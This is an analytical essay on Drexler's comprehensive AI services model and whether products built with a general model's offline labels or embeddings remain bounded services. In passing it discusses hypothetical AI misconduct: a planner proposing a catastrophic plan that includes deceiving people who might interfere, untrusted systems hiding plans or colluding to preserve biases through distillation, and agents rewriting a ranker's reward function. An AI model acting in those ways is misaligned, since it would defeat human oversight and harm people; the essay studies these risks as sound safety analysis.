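# Offline use of general AI models and the status of bounded AI services

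## Comprehensive AI services and the offline use of general models

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general ability comes from a growing set of task-focused services, including services that develop new ones. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals.

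Some AI products now in use look much like the services Drexler had in mind, with a small program that only filters advertisements or ranks a catalogue. But a far larger general-purpose model did some of the work beforehand, either labelling the examples the small program learned from or turning each catalogue item into a list of numbers. The larger model never answers a user. It is unclear whether such a product is still a bounded service in Drexler's sense, or whether the general model's abilities and risks have only moved to an earlier stage.

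### The 2019 proposal

Drexler was arguing against a long-standing view of advanced AI. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly imagined the explosion happening inside one system, an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites itself, grows more capable, and pursues open-ended goals about the state of the world. Such an agent would have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and protect its goals from change, because those things help with nearly any long-term aim.

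Drexler thought the agent was unnecessary. He argued that if advances in AI gradually make it possible to automate any human task, they will also make it possible to speed up AI research and, in the limit, automate it, because AI research is made up of human tasks. This doesn't require a system that modifies itself. One tool searches for better network designs, another tunes training settings, and engineers (or further tools) use the results to build the next generation. This is the feedback loop Good described, but it runs through a whole field of loosely connected work.

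Drexler treats general intelligence in the same way. Building a service is itself a task that a service can perform, so a collection of narrow services that includes this one can extend itself on demand to tasks it did not cover before. The collection can therefore be general even though there will always be some task for which nobody has built a service. This is what he means by "comprehensive", and he says explicitly that the C in CAIS is meant to be equivalent to the G in AGI.

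Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program, and adds that services typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, combined the two ideas by calling an AI system a service if it performs a task with limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. The definitions differ slightly, since Drexler's service is the task and Shah's is the system that performs it. This difference usually doesn't matter, but it does when two systems share the work behind one task and run at different times.

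Drexler's favourite example is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation, and then stops. To translate superbly, it would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, and Drexler expects developers to want it to have that knowledge. He argues that this doesn't make the system dangerous in the way an open-ended agent is, because training that rewards both quality and efficiency directs all of the system's knowledge to the passage it is translating. A service in his sense may therefore have any amount of knowledge about the world, provided it uses that knowledge only for its task.

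He also insists on distinguishing a product from the process that develops it. A translation system need not include the system that built it, and developers can test a fixed version at length before releasing it. They can also use far more computation and data to build the system than it will ever use in operation. The 2019 model therefore already allowed for resource-intensive development of a lightweight product. The AGI-agent picture lacks this separation because the agent is both the developer and the product.

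The model did not guarantee safety, and Drexler did not claim that it did. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He also warned that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents, or simply to do harm.

### General models, task models and what passes between them

For most of the history of machine learning, developers built one model for each problem. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes traditional machine learning as needing an entirely new model for a sufficiently different problem. In this report, a *task model* is the smaller model that serves users and does one job, such as classifying or ranking. A *general model*, also called a foundation model, has learned from broad data and can perform many unrelated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can translate a letter, write a program, or sort advertisements.

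A general model can help make a task model by labeling items. Engineers then train the task model to reproduce those labels from the items. A *hard label* is one chosen category, such as "prohibited". A *soft label* gives a probability for each category, such as 0.92 for "prohibited" and 0.08 for "allowed", which also shows how close the decision was.

Or the general model can supply embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers by which a model represents an item, so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

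cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a* as a vector. Two lists that point the same way score 1. Two random lists with hundreds of entries will almost always score close to 0, so a clearly positive score is a sign that the items are related. Drexler discussed embeddings at length in 2019, and one of the examples was product recommendation at the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

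Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page for developers, distinguishes two ways to run a trained model. In dynamic or online inference, the model produces an output when a request comes in. In static inference, also called offline or batch inference, the model processes a stored set of items in advance and the system keeps the outputs. Static inference lets a company use a slow, expensive model and check its outputs before anyone sees them, but the system can only serve outputs it has already stored, and updates typically take hours or days. *Offline batch use* of a general model means running it by static inference, with no user waiting.

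The *serving path* is everything that runs between a user's request and the system's response. The *upstream* stages, which come before the serving path, are training the general model, running it on data, and training the task model.

### A marketplace with ten million listings

Suppose an online marketplace has 10 million listings, and its rules prohibit some kinds of goods.

In variant A, the company runs a general model over all the listings during a weekend and has it give each one a hard label, "prohibited" or "allowed". That is about 58 listings a second for 48 hours, which is manageable with many copies of the model running in parallel. Engineers then train a small classifier on the listings and their labels. When a seller posts a new listing on Monday, the classifier labels it based on its text. The filter would keep working even if the company lost access to the general model.

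In variant B, the general model produces an embedding of 768 numbers for each listing. The company stores all 7.68 billion numbers, which take up roughly 31 gigabytes at four bytes each. A small model, the ranker, reads the stored embeddings and decides which listings a buyer sees first. It might, for instance, favour listings whose embeddings are close to those of items the buyer has just opened. A listing posted at noon has no embedding until the nightly run. If the company lost the general model, the ranker could still order the old listings, but new ones would never get the embeddings it needs.

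The variants also differ in when the general model's output is used. In A, the company uses the labels to train the classifier and could delete them afterwards. In B, the ranker uses the embeddings on every request.

A method developed for wildlife protection closely resembles Variant A. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find advertisements for products made from animals. Searching by keyword is not enough, because a search for "shark" on eBay also brings up toys, shirts and Shark vacuum cleaners. GPT-4 could tell these apart, but the researchers estimated that having it label 800,000 advertisements, one week's collection, would cost more than $17,000, so they had it label only a sample. Their method groups the advertisements by topic, draws some from a group that looks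 promising, has GPT-4 label them, and uses the labels to train a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. If the classifier does better than the previous version on advertisements that human experts have labelled, the method keeps the new version and draws from such groups more often.

The resulting classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 95 per cent (F1 combines the share of flagged advertisements that are relevant with the share of relevant ones found) and matched or beat GPT-4 at the same job. They were also narrow, as one would expect of task models. Barbosa and colleagues note that a classifier for small leather goods is no use for shark products, or vice versa. But even the small model in this case relied on general training, because BERT had been trained on general text before it was trained on advertisements.

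The nearest published systems fit variant B less closely. *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommender for the website of the software company Autodesk. A pretrained text encoder turns each item's title and description into numbers, which the system uses to compute and index the item's embedding in advance. A large language model turns a visitor's current session and past activity into further embeddings, working in the background shortly after the activity and writing the results to a store. When a request arrives, the system only has to combine stored numbers with a few other features and look for nearby items. Neither model has to run at that point, but the language model still responds to particular people while they browse, which the marketplace's nightly run never does.

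The Chinese video app Kuaishou uses a similar arrangement for local advertising. Its foundation model was built for recommendation and so is less general than GPT-4. *OneLatent* (2026) describes a system in which recent user behaviour triggers new runs of the foundation model, while the live path picks from candidates already in the cache. The company tested the system on 5 per cent of traffic for a week in September 2026. Advertising spend was about 5 per cent higher than in a control group of the same size, and the company then extended the system to all its traffic. How far the system counts as "offline" or "bounded" depends on how those terms are defined.

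### Two ways of looking at the same system

One side of the dispute calls the system a bounded service because only a small model doing one job runs when someone uses it. The other side argues that the system still depends on a general model, so general capability and its risks have moved to an earlier stage rather than disappeared.

Nobody seems to have argued in print about this exact boundary. Both positions apply arguments that Drexler and his critics made about AI services in general, so it would be a mistake to attribute views on marketplaces and nightly runs to them.

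The dispute could hardly have arisen in this form in 2019, because Drexler expected specialised systems at every stage. He described current AI as notoriously narrow and wrote that generality was a challenge, not a default. Different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French, and he would have been surprised if any single design had proved best for all three. He expected broad ability to come from matching each task to the right narrow service. He also expected development to rely on specialised tools for designing, training and testing.

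Some readers doubted this from the start. Shah thought deep learning had shown that training one system end to end tends to work better than assembling it from parts, and expected a single general agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once anyone could build such an agent. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, added that a general-purpose reasoner could replace many of the narrow services, and that the period CAIS describes might already be over by then.

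General models did come to supply many of the services. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In a 2023 retrospective, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology, the large language model, turned out to be able to translate, summarise, converse, answer medical questions and write code. Critics such as Matthew Barnett have counted this against Drexler's 2019 model of AI services. Drexler conceded less, arguing that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, and that generality makes this specialisation easier.

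The marketplace example shows what the change leaves unsettled. In the 2019 picture, the labels in variant A would have come from a tool built for labelling, which would itself be a bounded service in the development process. Instead, a model that could also have been used to write software or translate novels labels the listings. If both produced the same labels, the final classifier might have exactly the same weights.

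## What counts as bounded and what counts as offline

If two classifiers have exactly the same weights, either both are bounded services or neither is, though the pipelines behind them can differ. Whether the marketplace's filter is bounded therefore depends on which limits "bounded" refers to and which part of the system must have them.

### Limits on task, resources, time and knowledge

Shah briefly defines a service in terms of results, resources and time. Drexler lists more limits, saying that the objectives developers normally set are bounded in purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. For example, software for self-driving cars drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer biology would run experiments in particular laboratories.

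A limit on resources matters only when somebody sets it in advance and makes it tight enough to discourage unneeded work. Every program that finishes has used a finite amount of computation, including a general model that labels 10 million listings over a weekend. Drexler relies on this kind of pressure when he argues that developers who count computing costs against a system will end up with one that can do little beyond its task, because extra abilities take resources to build and run.

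A time limit can apply to how long a run lasts or to how far ahead its objective reaches. Translation is limited in both ways, since it takes seconds and nothing that happens after the text comes back affects the quality of the translation. A program that spends one minute writing a ten-year plan is limited only in the first way. Drexler wants both limits. He writes that when an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects contribute no value, so optimisation does not aim at them.

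Knowledge is the one limit he does not require, as his translation example shows. He treats a translation system as a function from one string of text to another:

string → string

Drexler describes two ways of restricting what an AI system can do. Developers can divide a job among components that each have little knowledge, or they can train a component on a single task without limiting its knowledge. Translation needs the second approach because a text can be about anything. Google had already trained one network of 278 million parameters on 12 language pairs, and inside it, sentences with the same meaning had similar representations whatever language they came from. A later Google design reached 137 billion parameters by routing text among specialised sub-networks. Drexler expected the best divisions between such sub-networks to be soft, because translating a history of chemistry takes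 some knowledge of both subjects. He thought many other tasks could follow the same pattern but left open how many.

If limiting the task is enough to make a service bounded, then a bounded service can use a general model to handle live requests, and offline use is not necessary. For example, a company could send each customer's letter to GPT-4 with a fixed instruction to translate it, return the result and discard everything else. On Drexler's terms that would be a translation service, even though the general model runs while the customer waits.

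His argument is somewhat weaker for general models. He had in mind a system trained for translation and claimed that an efficient one would never plan a vehicle's path. A general model can do both. Its training doesn't confine it to the assigned task, so the surrounding software has to, by controlling what goes in, what may come out and when the run ends.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a language model, cut down to 375 million parameters, that scores search results while the user waits. The software runs the model once over the query and the items, reads the scores at the final position and immediately clears the working memory. The model never generates text. This use is online by any definition, but it is about as bounded as a language model can be.

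### A planner can be a service too

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why being bounded would stop a planning service from answering a request for a cancer cure with a plan that leads to human extinction and includes steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person might read the plan and reject it, but Wei Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had connected the planner directly to machines that would carry the plan out.

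Shah conceded the point. He replied that dangerous subgoals could still appear, but "one level up", as parts of the plan rather than aims of the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, partly because people can inspect a plan more easily than the inside of a model, though he admitted he could not really say why. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that Drexler would accept the example. To McCluskey, curing cancer seemed too broad to count as a bounded goal, and he read Drexler as wanting people to break it into narrower tasks first. Shah answered that a plan maker does qualify as a service by his own definition.

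Much of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of time, since the planner runs briefly but may return a plan that covers decades and the whole world. It passes Shah's test, which is based on what the system delivers and uses up, but arguably fails Drexler's longer list, which also limits purpose and side effects. A third commenter, ESRogs, thought the important thing was how bounded the task is. A program that trains only on the board game Go could become vastly better at it than any human without ever trying to acquire more computers in the outside world. ESRogs asked how much looser a task could get before training stopped keeping a system focused on it, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

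So a bounded service can still return something catastrophic. The marketplace filter avoids most of that danger because each output is only "prohibited" or "allowed", which can't contain harmful steps the way a plan can. However, 10 million such outputs can together hold 1.25 megabytes of information. The filter can also cause ordinary harm while staying within its bounds. For example, wrongly blocking a shop's legal goods may ruin its owner.

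### Which part has to be bounded

People who call an AI product bounded may be describing the general model's weights, the task model, the serving path, or the whole pipeline, including its refreshes (later runs that update labels, embeddings or the task model). Whether the marketplace counts as bounded depends on which of these they mean.

| What "bounded" describes | Variant A: labels for a filter | Variant B: embeddings for a ranker |
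|---|---|---|
| The general model's weights | No: they can serve for unrelated tasks | No: they can serve for unrelated tasks |
| The task model | Yes: one text in, one of two labels out | Yes: stored numbers in, an order of listings out |
| The serving path | Yes: it contains the classifier and no output of the general model | Yes, but every request uses the general model's output |
| The pipeline with its refreshes | Yes, if the labelling happens once | Each nightly run is, but the series has no end date |

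Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, so the weights alone are not a service, because they do nothing until someone runs them. The weekend labelling run is a service, with the marketplace's engineers as its client, and the filter is a separate service that runs later. Shah defines the service as the system, so anyone using his definition must first decide whether the general model and the classifier belong to one system or two. Drexler's wording avoids that decision, but it also makes it easy to overlook how much the filter depends on the labelling run.

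The filter depends on the general model for more than accuracy. Drexler points out that nobody writes a formal specification of what it means to translate. The training data, the objective and the resource limits define the task implicitly. In variant A, the general model therefore partly defines the filter's task. Engineers fixed the two possible outputs, but the practical meaning of "prohibited" depends on 10 million labels that nobody has read in full. If the general model consistently treats antique ivory as allowed, the filter will learn to allow it, even though the marketplace never wrote that rule.

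The pipeline is the hardest case to judge. Drexler counts upgrading a service as a bounded task, along with monitoring its quality and collecting data from its use. A thousand nightly runs would then be a thousand bounded tasks. This seems right as long as each run starts afresh and processes whatever listings arrived that day. It is less convincing when the results of one run shape the next, because the runs together can then produce a large change that no single run was set to make.

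People who call the filter bounded because only a small classifier runs are talking about the serving path, while those who object that a general model did the difficult part are talking about the weights or the pipeline. Both may be right, and which answer matters depends on the concern. A seller with a blocked listing has a problem with the classifier, but a government worried about the theft of powerful models cares about the weights. The marketplace may never have held those weights if it rented access from a supplier.

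### Conditions for offline use

Google's distinction between static and dynamic inference concerns when a model runs. It leaves open what the model may produce, whether anything learns from users, and whether anybody checks the results. These matter as much as timing when the question is whether a system stays within bounds. Offline use, in the sense needed here, therefore has four conditions:

- No live call: the system answers every request without running the general model.
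- Fixed format: everything the general model produces takes a form that engineers chose beforehand, such as one label from a short list or a list of 768 numbers.
- No learning in use: between refreshes, neither the weights nor the stored outputs change in response to users.
- Review before each refresh: people, or tests that people have set, check the new outputs or the new task model and can stop them from reaching users.

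The fixed format is meant to exclude the planner. Writing a business strategy in an overnight run would involve no live call to the general model, but the model could propose almost anything.

The ban on learning builds on Drexler's observation that AI systems can act without learning, so each released version can be a fixed piece of software. Shah thought this did not address the usual worry about systems that learn or plan while they run, possibly using an external memory. The condition therefore covers stored outputs as well as weights. For example, a ranker with frozen weights can still change its behaviour from minute to minute if something keeps rewriting the numbers it reads.

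Offline outputs can be reviewed before any user sees them. The wildlife-trafficking method of Barbosa and colleagues included such a review. With live predictions, according to Google's course, monitoring overall quality reveals problems only after they have spread.

Variant A meets all four conditions if the engineers test the classifier before they install it. Variant B meets them if a person or a test can block a bad nightly run. Many real systems are harder to classify.

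### Hard cases

Suppose a company has a general model write a million answers to likely questions and then serves them from a table. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025) describes such a system, in which a powerful language model writes full responses in advance and lightweight models on small devices interact with users. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) describes a stricter version that runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Its answers come from chosen source documents, each answer must pass a check against its source before it is stored, and the small model that faces the user may only relay it. With these restrictions, the system cannot handle open-ended questions.

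A table of answers that a general model wrote in advance involves no live call and no learning. It does not keep to a fixed format, because a free-text answer can contain nearly anything, including a plan. It is also hard to review. At one minute per answer, one person would need about eight years of full-time reading to check a million answers, so the company has to rely on samples or automatic checks. The system is still bounded, and in one respect its bounds are unusually firm, since every answer it can give exists before the first user arrives. But its users read what the general model wrote, whereas a buyer in the marketplace sees only listings that other people wrote.

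Search is harder to keep offline, because no store of outputs can cover everything people might type. The usual compromise is to prepare one side of the search in advance. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes the embeddings of shops, dishes and groceries beforehand but embeds each query on arrival. The query encoder starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, a general language model. The engineers retrain only its last three layers, to preserve what it learned before. Most of a general model therefore still runs when someone searches.

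This breaks the rule against live calls. The other conditions can still hold, since the output is always a list of between 128 and 1,536 numbers and retraining happens every two weeks, not during use. Under the translation argument, the query encoder still counts as bounded, because it turns a short text into a list of numbers and stops. *Retail Product Search* (2026) describes a much smaller encoder used at the American retailer Target. Its embeddings have 384 numbers, and a cache lets repeated searches skip the model. The cache makes live calls rarer but does not eliminate them, and it is debatable whether such a small encoder counts as a general model.

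It is possible to take the large model out of the query side altogether. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LightRetriever*, use the fact that queries are endlessly varied but the vocabulary of a language model is finite. (The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) They run the full model once on every token and store the resulting lists of numbers in a table *E*. The embedding of a query with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is then just the average of the stored lists:

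*q* = (*E*[*t*₁] + … + *E*[*t*ₙ]) / *n*

The full model still computes the document embeddings offline. Computing the table with an encoder of 8 billion parameters took less than 20 seconds on eight processors. The time to encode 65,536 queries fell from 109 seconds to 0.04. Retrieval got somewhat worse, with scores falling from 56.8 to 54.4 on a set of English tests and from 67.6 to 63.0 on a Chinese set. An average also ignores word order, so this part of the system cannot distinguish "milk without chocolate" from "chocolate without milk". The method combines it with a count of matching words, which ignores order too. In exchange for these losses, the search engine meets the rule against live calls.

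Batches that include user feedback raise a different problem. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Meta that keeps language-model inference out of live requests. The system periodically recomputes an embedding for each user from their recent activity and stores it for quick lookup. If a company did this every hour, no request would wait for the language model and the format would be fixed. Each version would also stay unchanged until the next, so on paper the system would not learn in use.

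Hourly batches mean 8,760 refreshes a year, far too many for people to review and approve one by one. Automatic tests can catch a corrupted file or a sudden drop in quality, but they will miss a slow drift if they compare each batch only with the one before. When nothing can stop a bad refresh, the company in effect has a system that learns from its users with an hour's delay. The recommenders at Autodesk and Kuaishou shorten the delay further, because users' behaviour triggers new runs. They leave no fixed version to review, so they also break the ban on learning in use.

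In such a system, the ranker and its serving path remain bounded. It is less clear that the pipeline does, because what people see affects what they click, which affects the next batch. Whether this gives the system an incentive to steer people is a separate question.

Companies can slow the retraining of weights more easily than the updating of user embeddings. Xu and colleagues froze a conventional model and one built on a language model, then tracked their prediction error for three days. By the third day the conventional model was 4.3 per cent worse than a version retrained daily. The other model started about 2.2 per cent better than that daily version and kept nearly all of its lead. Uber retrains every two weeks, or 26 times a year, which people can realistically check. Ling and colleagues report that engineers also reviewed the accuracy of the language model that labelled the hardest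 training examples.

If the marketplace's labeller has access to the web and some tools, it can look up a brand, open the seller's own site or run a short program before choosing between "prohibited" and "allowed". The run is still offline in the sense that no user is waiting, though the model is connected to the internet throughout. The final label still has only two possible values, but this access breaks the fixed format because the searches, page requests and programs are outputs too. They can affect the world before anyone sees the label.

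Web access also removes a safeguard that Drexler relies on to some extent. He argues that people can know the scope of a system's information without understanding its internal workings, because information absent from its inputs in training and use will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was not given, but only within limits; nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics alone. A labeller that can open any page has no such boundary on its information, and its scope of action is no longer bounded, although its purpose still is. Engineers could restore most of the limit by giving it a stored, read-only copy of selected pages.

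In the last case, the general model writes the ranker's code and does not work on the listings themselves. YouTube already works partly this way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program that ranks videos. An "offline agent" runs every five minutes to suggest changes, start training runs and score the results. A typical change affects about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long. An "online agent" ranks the candidates once a day, assigns live traffic to the best ones and records how viewers respond. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

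No Gemini model has to run when a viewer opens the page. But program code is not a fixed format, and some viewers receive the candidate rankers before any engineer has reviewed the results. The outcomes of these live tests also go into a journal that shapes later proposals.

Drexler would probably call much of this bounded, since he argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is also a bounded task. However, he adds that such work involves no "open-ended, world-affecting activity", and an agent that runs experiments on YouTube's viewers does affect the world. The agents can also rewrite the reward function, the formula that defines what the ranker optimises for. One change YouTube launched added a signal for whether a viewer was actively engaging with the site. The general model therefore helps to choose the ranker's goal, whereas in variant A it influences where the line between two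 labels falls. People still set the long-term measures of success, so the pipeline's purpose is limited, but much more loosely than "sort these listings into two groups".

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar system with stricter gates at the Chinese games company NetEase. Language models propose and write changes to a recommender, while conventional software runs the tests and applies the rules. Engineers choose which changes go to live tests, so a person approves every change before it reaches users. A formal launch review then decides on full release. In several months the system completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine documented launch reviews showed gains in live use.

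Even so, Zhang and colleagues found a weakness that a review at the end can miss. When the system accepts a change, the changed program becomes the baseline for later experiments. Test scores are noisy, so some accepted changes only look good by luck. If the scores of a hundred useless changes have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the best change will appear to improve the score by about 0.25 points on average. Repeating this makes the results appear to keep improving without any real progress, which they call the "KEEP ratchet". Comparing each version only with its predecessor cannot reveal the problem, so the review also needs fresh data and an unchanged old version.

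## The case that the deployed system remains a bounded service

Reviews and fresh test data help to catch a bad version of a deployed system. They matter less if the system could never do much harm to begin with, and Drexler's 2019 report contains the parts of an argument that this can be so even when a far more general system helped to build it. Drexler made the four claims below in different places and never applied them to a filter trained on a general model's labels. Put together and applied to that case, they are:

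1. Development and application are separable, so a product need not contain the abilities of the system that developed it.
2. A product need not inherit all the information held by the system that produced it.
3. A system cannot use information that is absent from its inputs, and pressure on costs removes abilities its task does not need.
4. Developers can test a stable product before they release it.

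If all four claims are true, the marketplace's filter can be a bounded service even though a general model labelled its training examples. Most of the claims are about what developers can do, which is enough to rebut the view that general capability must carry over into the product. Whether a particular filter lacks that capability depends on how its engineers built it.

### A product without its developer's abilities

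Unlike the marketplace's general model, the filter can't write software or translate novels. It also can't train another filter, just as Drexler's translation system need not include the system that built it.

Frequent refreshes seem to undo this separation. Suppose sellers of ivory start calling it resin. If the company uses a general model to relabel its listings every night and retrains the filter on the results, the filter may catch the new wording by morning. To the sellers, the marketplace appears to learn, and it does so because the general model can recognise ivory under another name.

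Drexler's examples include this kind of exchange. He expected developers to pool the experience of self-driving cars, so that a central system could learn from millions of miles of driving a day and improve every car's software. A car that receives this software doesn't gain the ability to develop it. Likewise, Tuesday's filter has gained only the ability to spot "resin", while the ability to adapt remains in the pipeline.

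This seems right about abilities, but the separation matters less as refreshes become more frequent. A company that relabelled and retrained every minute would still have a filter with no general abilities, but its service would depend on the general model almost as closely as if it called the model directly. People also couldn't check each version, just as they couldn't check each hourly batch of user embeddings.

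### Compressing an untrusted system

Even if the filter can't write software, its weights might still hold something from the model that labelled its examples. In section 30 of his report, Drexler argues that what a system builds need not contain all the information the system has. He imagines a much worse situation than the marketplace's, in which researchers are about to build opaque, self-improving systems whose knowledge and goals they cannot determine. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a single indivisible capacity to learn almost anything.

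The researchers in his example then take four steps:

1. They go back to saved versions from before the trouble began and repeat the development with different training data, simulated environments and objectives. This produces a varied group of systems that can build other AI systems.
2. They have these systems compete to write a *learning kernel*, a compact program that can produce systems for a range of demonstration tasks when given computing power and some standard components. The tasks might include translation, robot control, theorem proving and spacecraft design, so only a general learner will do.
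3. Among the kernels that meet the required standard on these tasks, they favour the shortest.
4. They train the winning kernel on data they have chosen, to make systems for particular jobs.

Drexler describes the score in step 3 as a weighted sum. In symbols, the competing systems try to minimise

*L*(*K*) + *λR*(*K*)

where *L*(*K*) is the number of bits in a string that unpacks into the kernel *K*, *R*(*K*) measures the resources the kernel uses as it expands, and *λ* is small, so that length matters most. Resource use counts only enough to rule out kernels that are absurdly slow.

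Every stored fact worsens a kernel's score by making it longer. A kernel that will later learn English from training data gains nothing by carrying an English dictionary, and the same goes for geography, history and most of chemistry. Drexler concludes that the competition would strip out virtually all knowledge of the world, including whatever a system would need to make concrete plans in it. The kernel could still learn, but the researchers would control what it learned from then on.

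Drexler (2015) had already described the scheme more fully in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, where MDL stands for minimum description length. He pointed out that infants can learn any language without starting with any vocabulary. A kernel without a vocabulary could not deduce one, because logic and physics don't determine whether it should produce a dictionary of Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. After the compression, researchers would teach different specialities to separate copies of the kernel and record what each copy had received. They could then compress each specialist again, which could leave it unable to learn anything further.

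He also considered whether the original system might hide a plan where nobody could find it, inside parts of the program that the task needs. He answered that the compression process could replace those parts with new, compact ones that have the same function, so nobody would have to understand the unnecessarily complicated originals.

This is a good answer for detailed plans, which take many bits to encode. It is weaker for a simple bias, such as a slight preference for one supplier's components, which might take only a few bits and so could survive a good deal of compression. The answer also assumes that the systems doing the compressing are not colluding to preserve something. To prevent that, Drexler relies on competition among varied systems and on going back to an early enough version.

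### Labels are not selected for shortness

The marketplace has no competition like the one in section 30, where the untrusted systems write the product and lose points for every extra bit. In variant A, the general model writes labels, and an ordinary training program turns them into a filter. The engineers want accurate labels, and usually more of them, and no step favours a set of labels that carries less information.

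The 1.25-megabyte limit on 10 million labels restricts how much they can hold, but not what. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels are wrong. An accuracy check counts the 200,000 errors, but many different sets of 200,000 listings would give the same count. The choice among them could carry up to

*N* × [−*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)]

bits, where *N* is the number of labels and *ε* the error rate. With *N* = 10 million and *ε* = 0.02, that comes to about 1.4 million bits, or 177 kilobytes. This is a ceiling, and a small filter would learn general patterns and lose most of the detail. Still, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can differ in ways that nothing in the process selects against, and experiments on subliminal learning have found that a teacher's traits can sometimes reach a student through data that seems unrelated to them.

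Soft labels can carry more information. One four-byte probability per listing adds up to 40 megabytes, and variant B's embeddings are far larger. Section 30 therefore can't show that the filter is clean. It supports only the weaker claim that a product doesn't have to contain everything its producer contains.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) provides direct evidence for that point. The researchers trained a student model on some facts and on questions that follow a chain from one fact to the next. They then made teachers from the same starting model. One teacher, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered every question about a set of facts the student had never seen, but solved only 0.6 per cent of new problems that combine facts in a branching structure. Another teacher solved all of the branching problems but answered none of the questions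 about unseen facts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. The student learned skills this way but not facts, presumably because the teacher cannot score a fact that the student never mentions.

So a student model can finish training without some of its teacher's knowledge. But the skill did transfer, and the marketplace uses a different method, in which its general model labels text that other people wrote.

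Other results suggest that a student can inherit much from its teacher, including its weaknesses, even when the two models come from different families. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) tested a student based on Qwen3 that learned from written explanations by Intern-S1-mini, a science model. The student's score on the target task rose from 19.3 to 31.3. When the researchers first tuned the teacher so heavily that it did worse outside that task, the student did even better on the task but also got worse elsewhere.

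These explanations were whole passages of text, whereas the marketplace's labels are single choices, so the result is a warning against sending more than labels. If engineers also trained the filter on the general model's reasons for each decision, the filter might be better, but it would be harder to argue that it had learned little else from the general model.

### Absent information and the price of spare abilities

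Drexler's claim about absent information depends on what a system has seen in training as well as in use. A filter trained from scratch on only listings and labels has had little chance to learn organic chemistry. A filter based on BERT has already had general training, so its engineers can rule out much less about what it knows. For this filter, that earlier training may matter more than the labels.

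He adds that limits on information carry through a system of connected components, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. This works well when the upstream component has little information. A general model has a vast amount, so the marketplace has to rely on the labels being narrow instead.

The other half of the claim rests on computing costs. Drexler illustrates this argument by noting that a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. A system could still do things its developers don't know about, he writes, but not things that are "both costly and irrelevant" to its job. Planning takes computation too, so pressure to reduce computing costs should discourage elaborate schemes that no one thought to forbid.

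That test may not eliminate irrelevant abilities if they are cheap, and general models raise this problem. If a company can buy a model that does a thousand things for less than it would cost to build one that does a single thing, it has little reason to remove the 999 abilities it doesn't need.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) of the chip company NVIDIA measured how much general knowledge a model keeps after it is trained for a narrow job, in this case sorting financial headlines into 35 classes. Their teacher model was a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. They tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

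| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|
| Teacher before training on headlines | 83.6 |
| Full-size model after training on headlines | about 82 |
| Half-size model before training on headlines | 40.3 |
| Model at 16 per cent of full size, after training | about 25 to 27 |

Training on headlines hardly touched the full-size model's general knowledge. Cutting the model down removed nearly all of it, while the ability to classify headlines held up much better. The best of the smallest models had an F1 score, averaged over the classes, of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for a full-size model trained in a similar way. (Both scores measure agreement with the teacher.)

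This fits Drexler's argument, because he expected limits on resources, not just a narrow task, to remove the extra abilities. It also shows that we can learn little about a model's other abilities from the label "headline classifier", since the full-size version fit that label and could still pass a broad exam.

The form of the training data also affected how much general knowledge the model kept. Ghita and colleagues found that updating the half-size model's weights using labels alone erased more general knowledge as the number of headlines grew. When they instead froze the original weights and trained small additions on the labels, the model kept roughly the general knowledge it had after being cut down. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its labels restored some general knowledge, even though every example was about financial news. A small model trained only on labels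 therefore looks like a good choice for someone who wants the marketplace's filter to be narrow.

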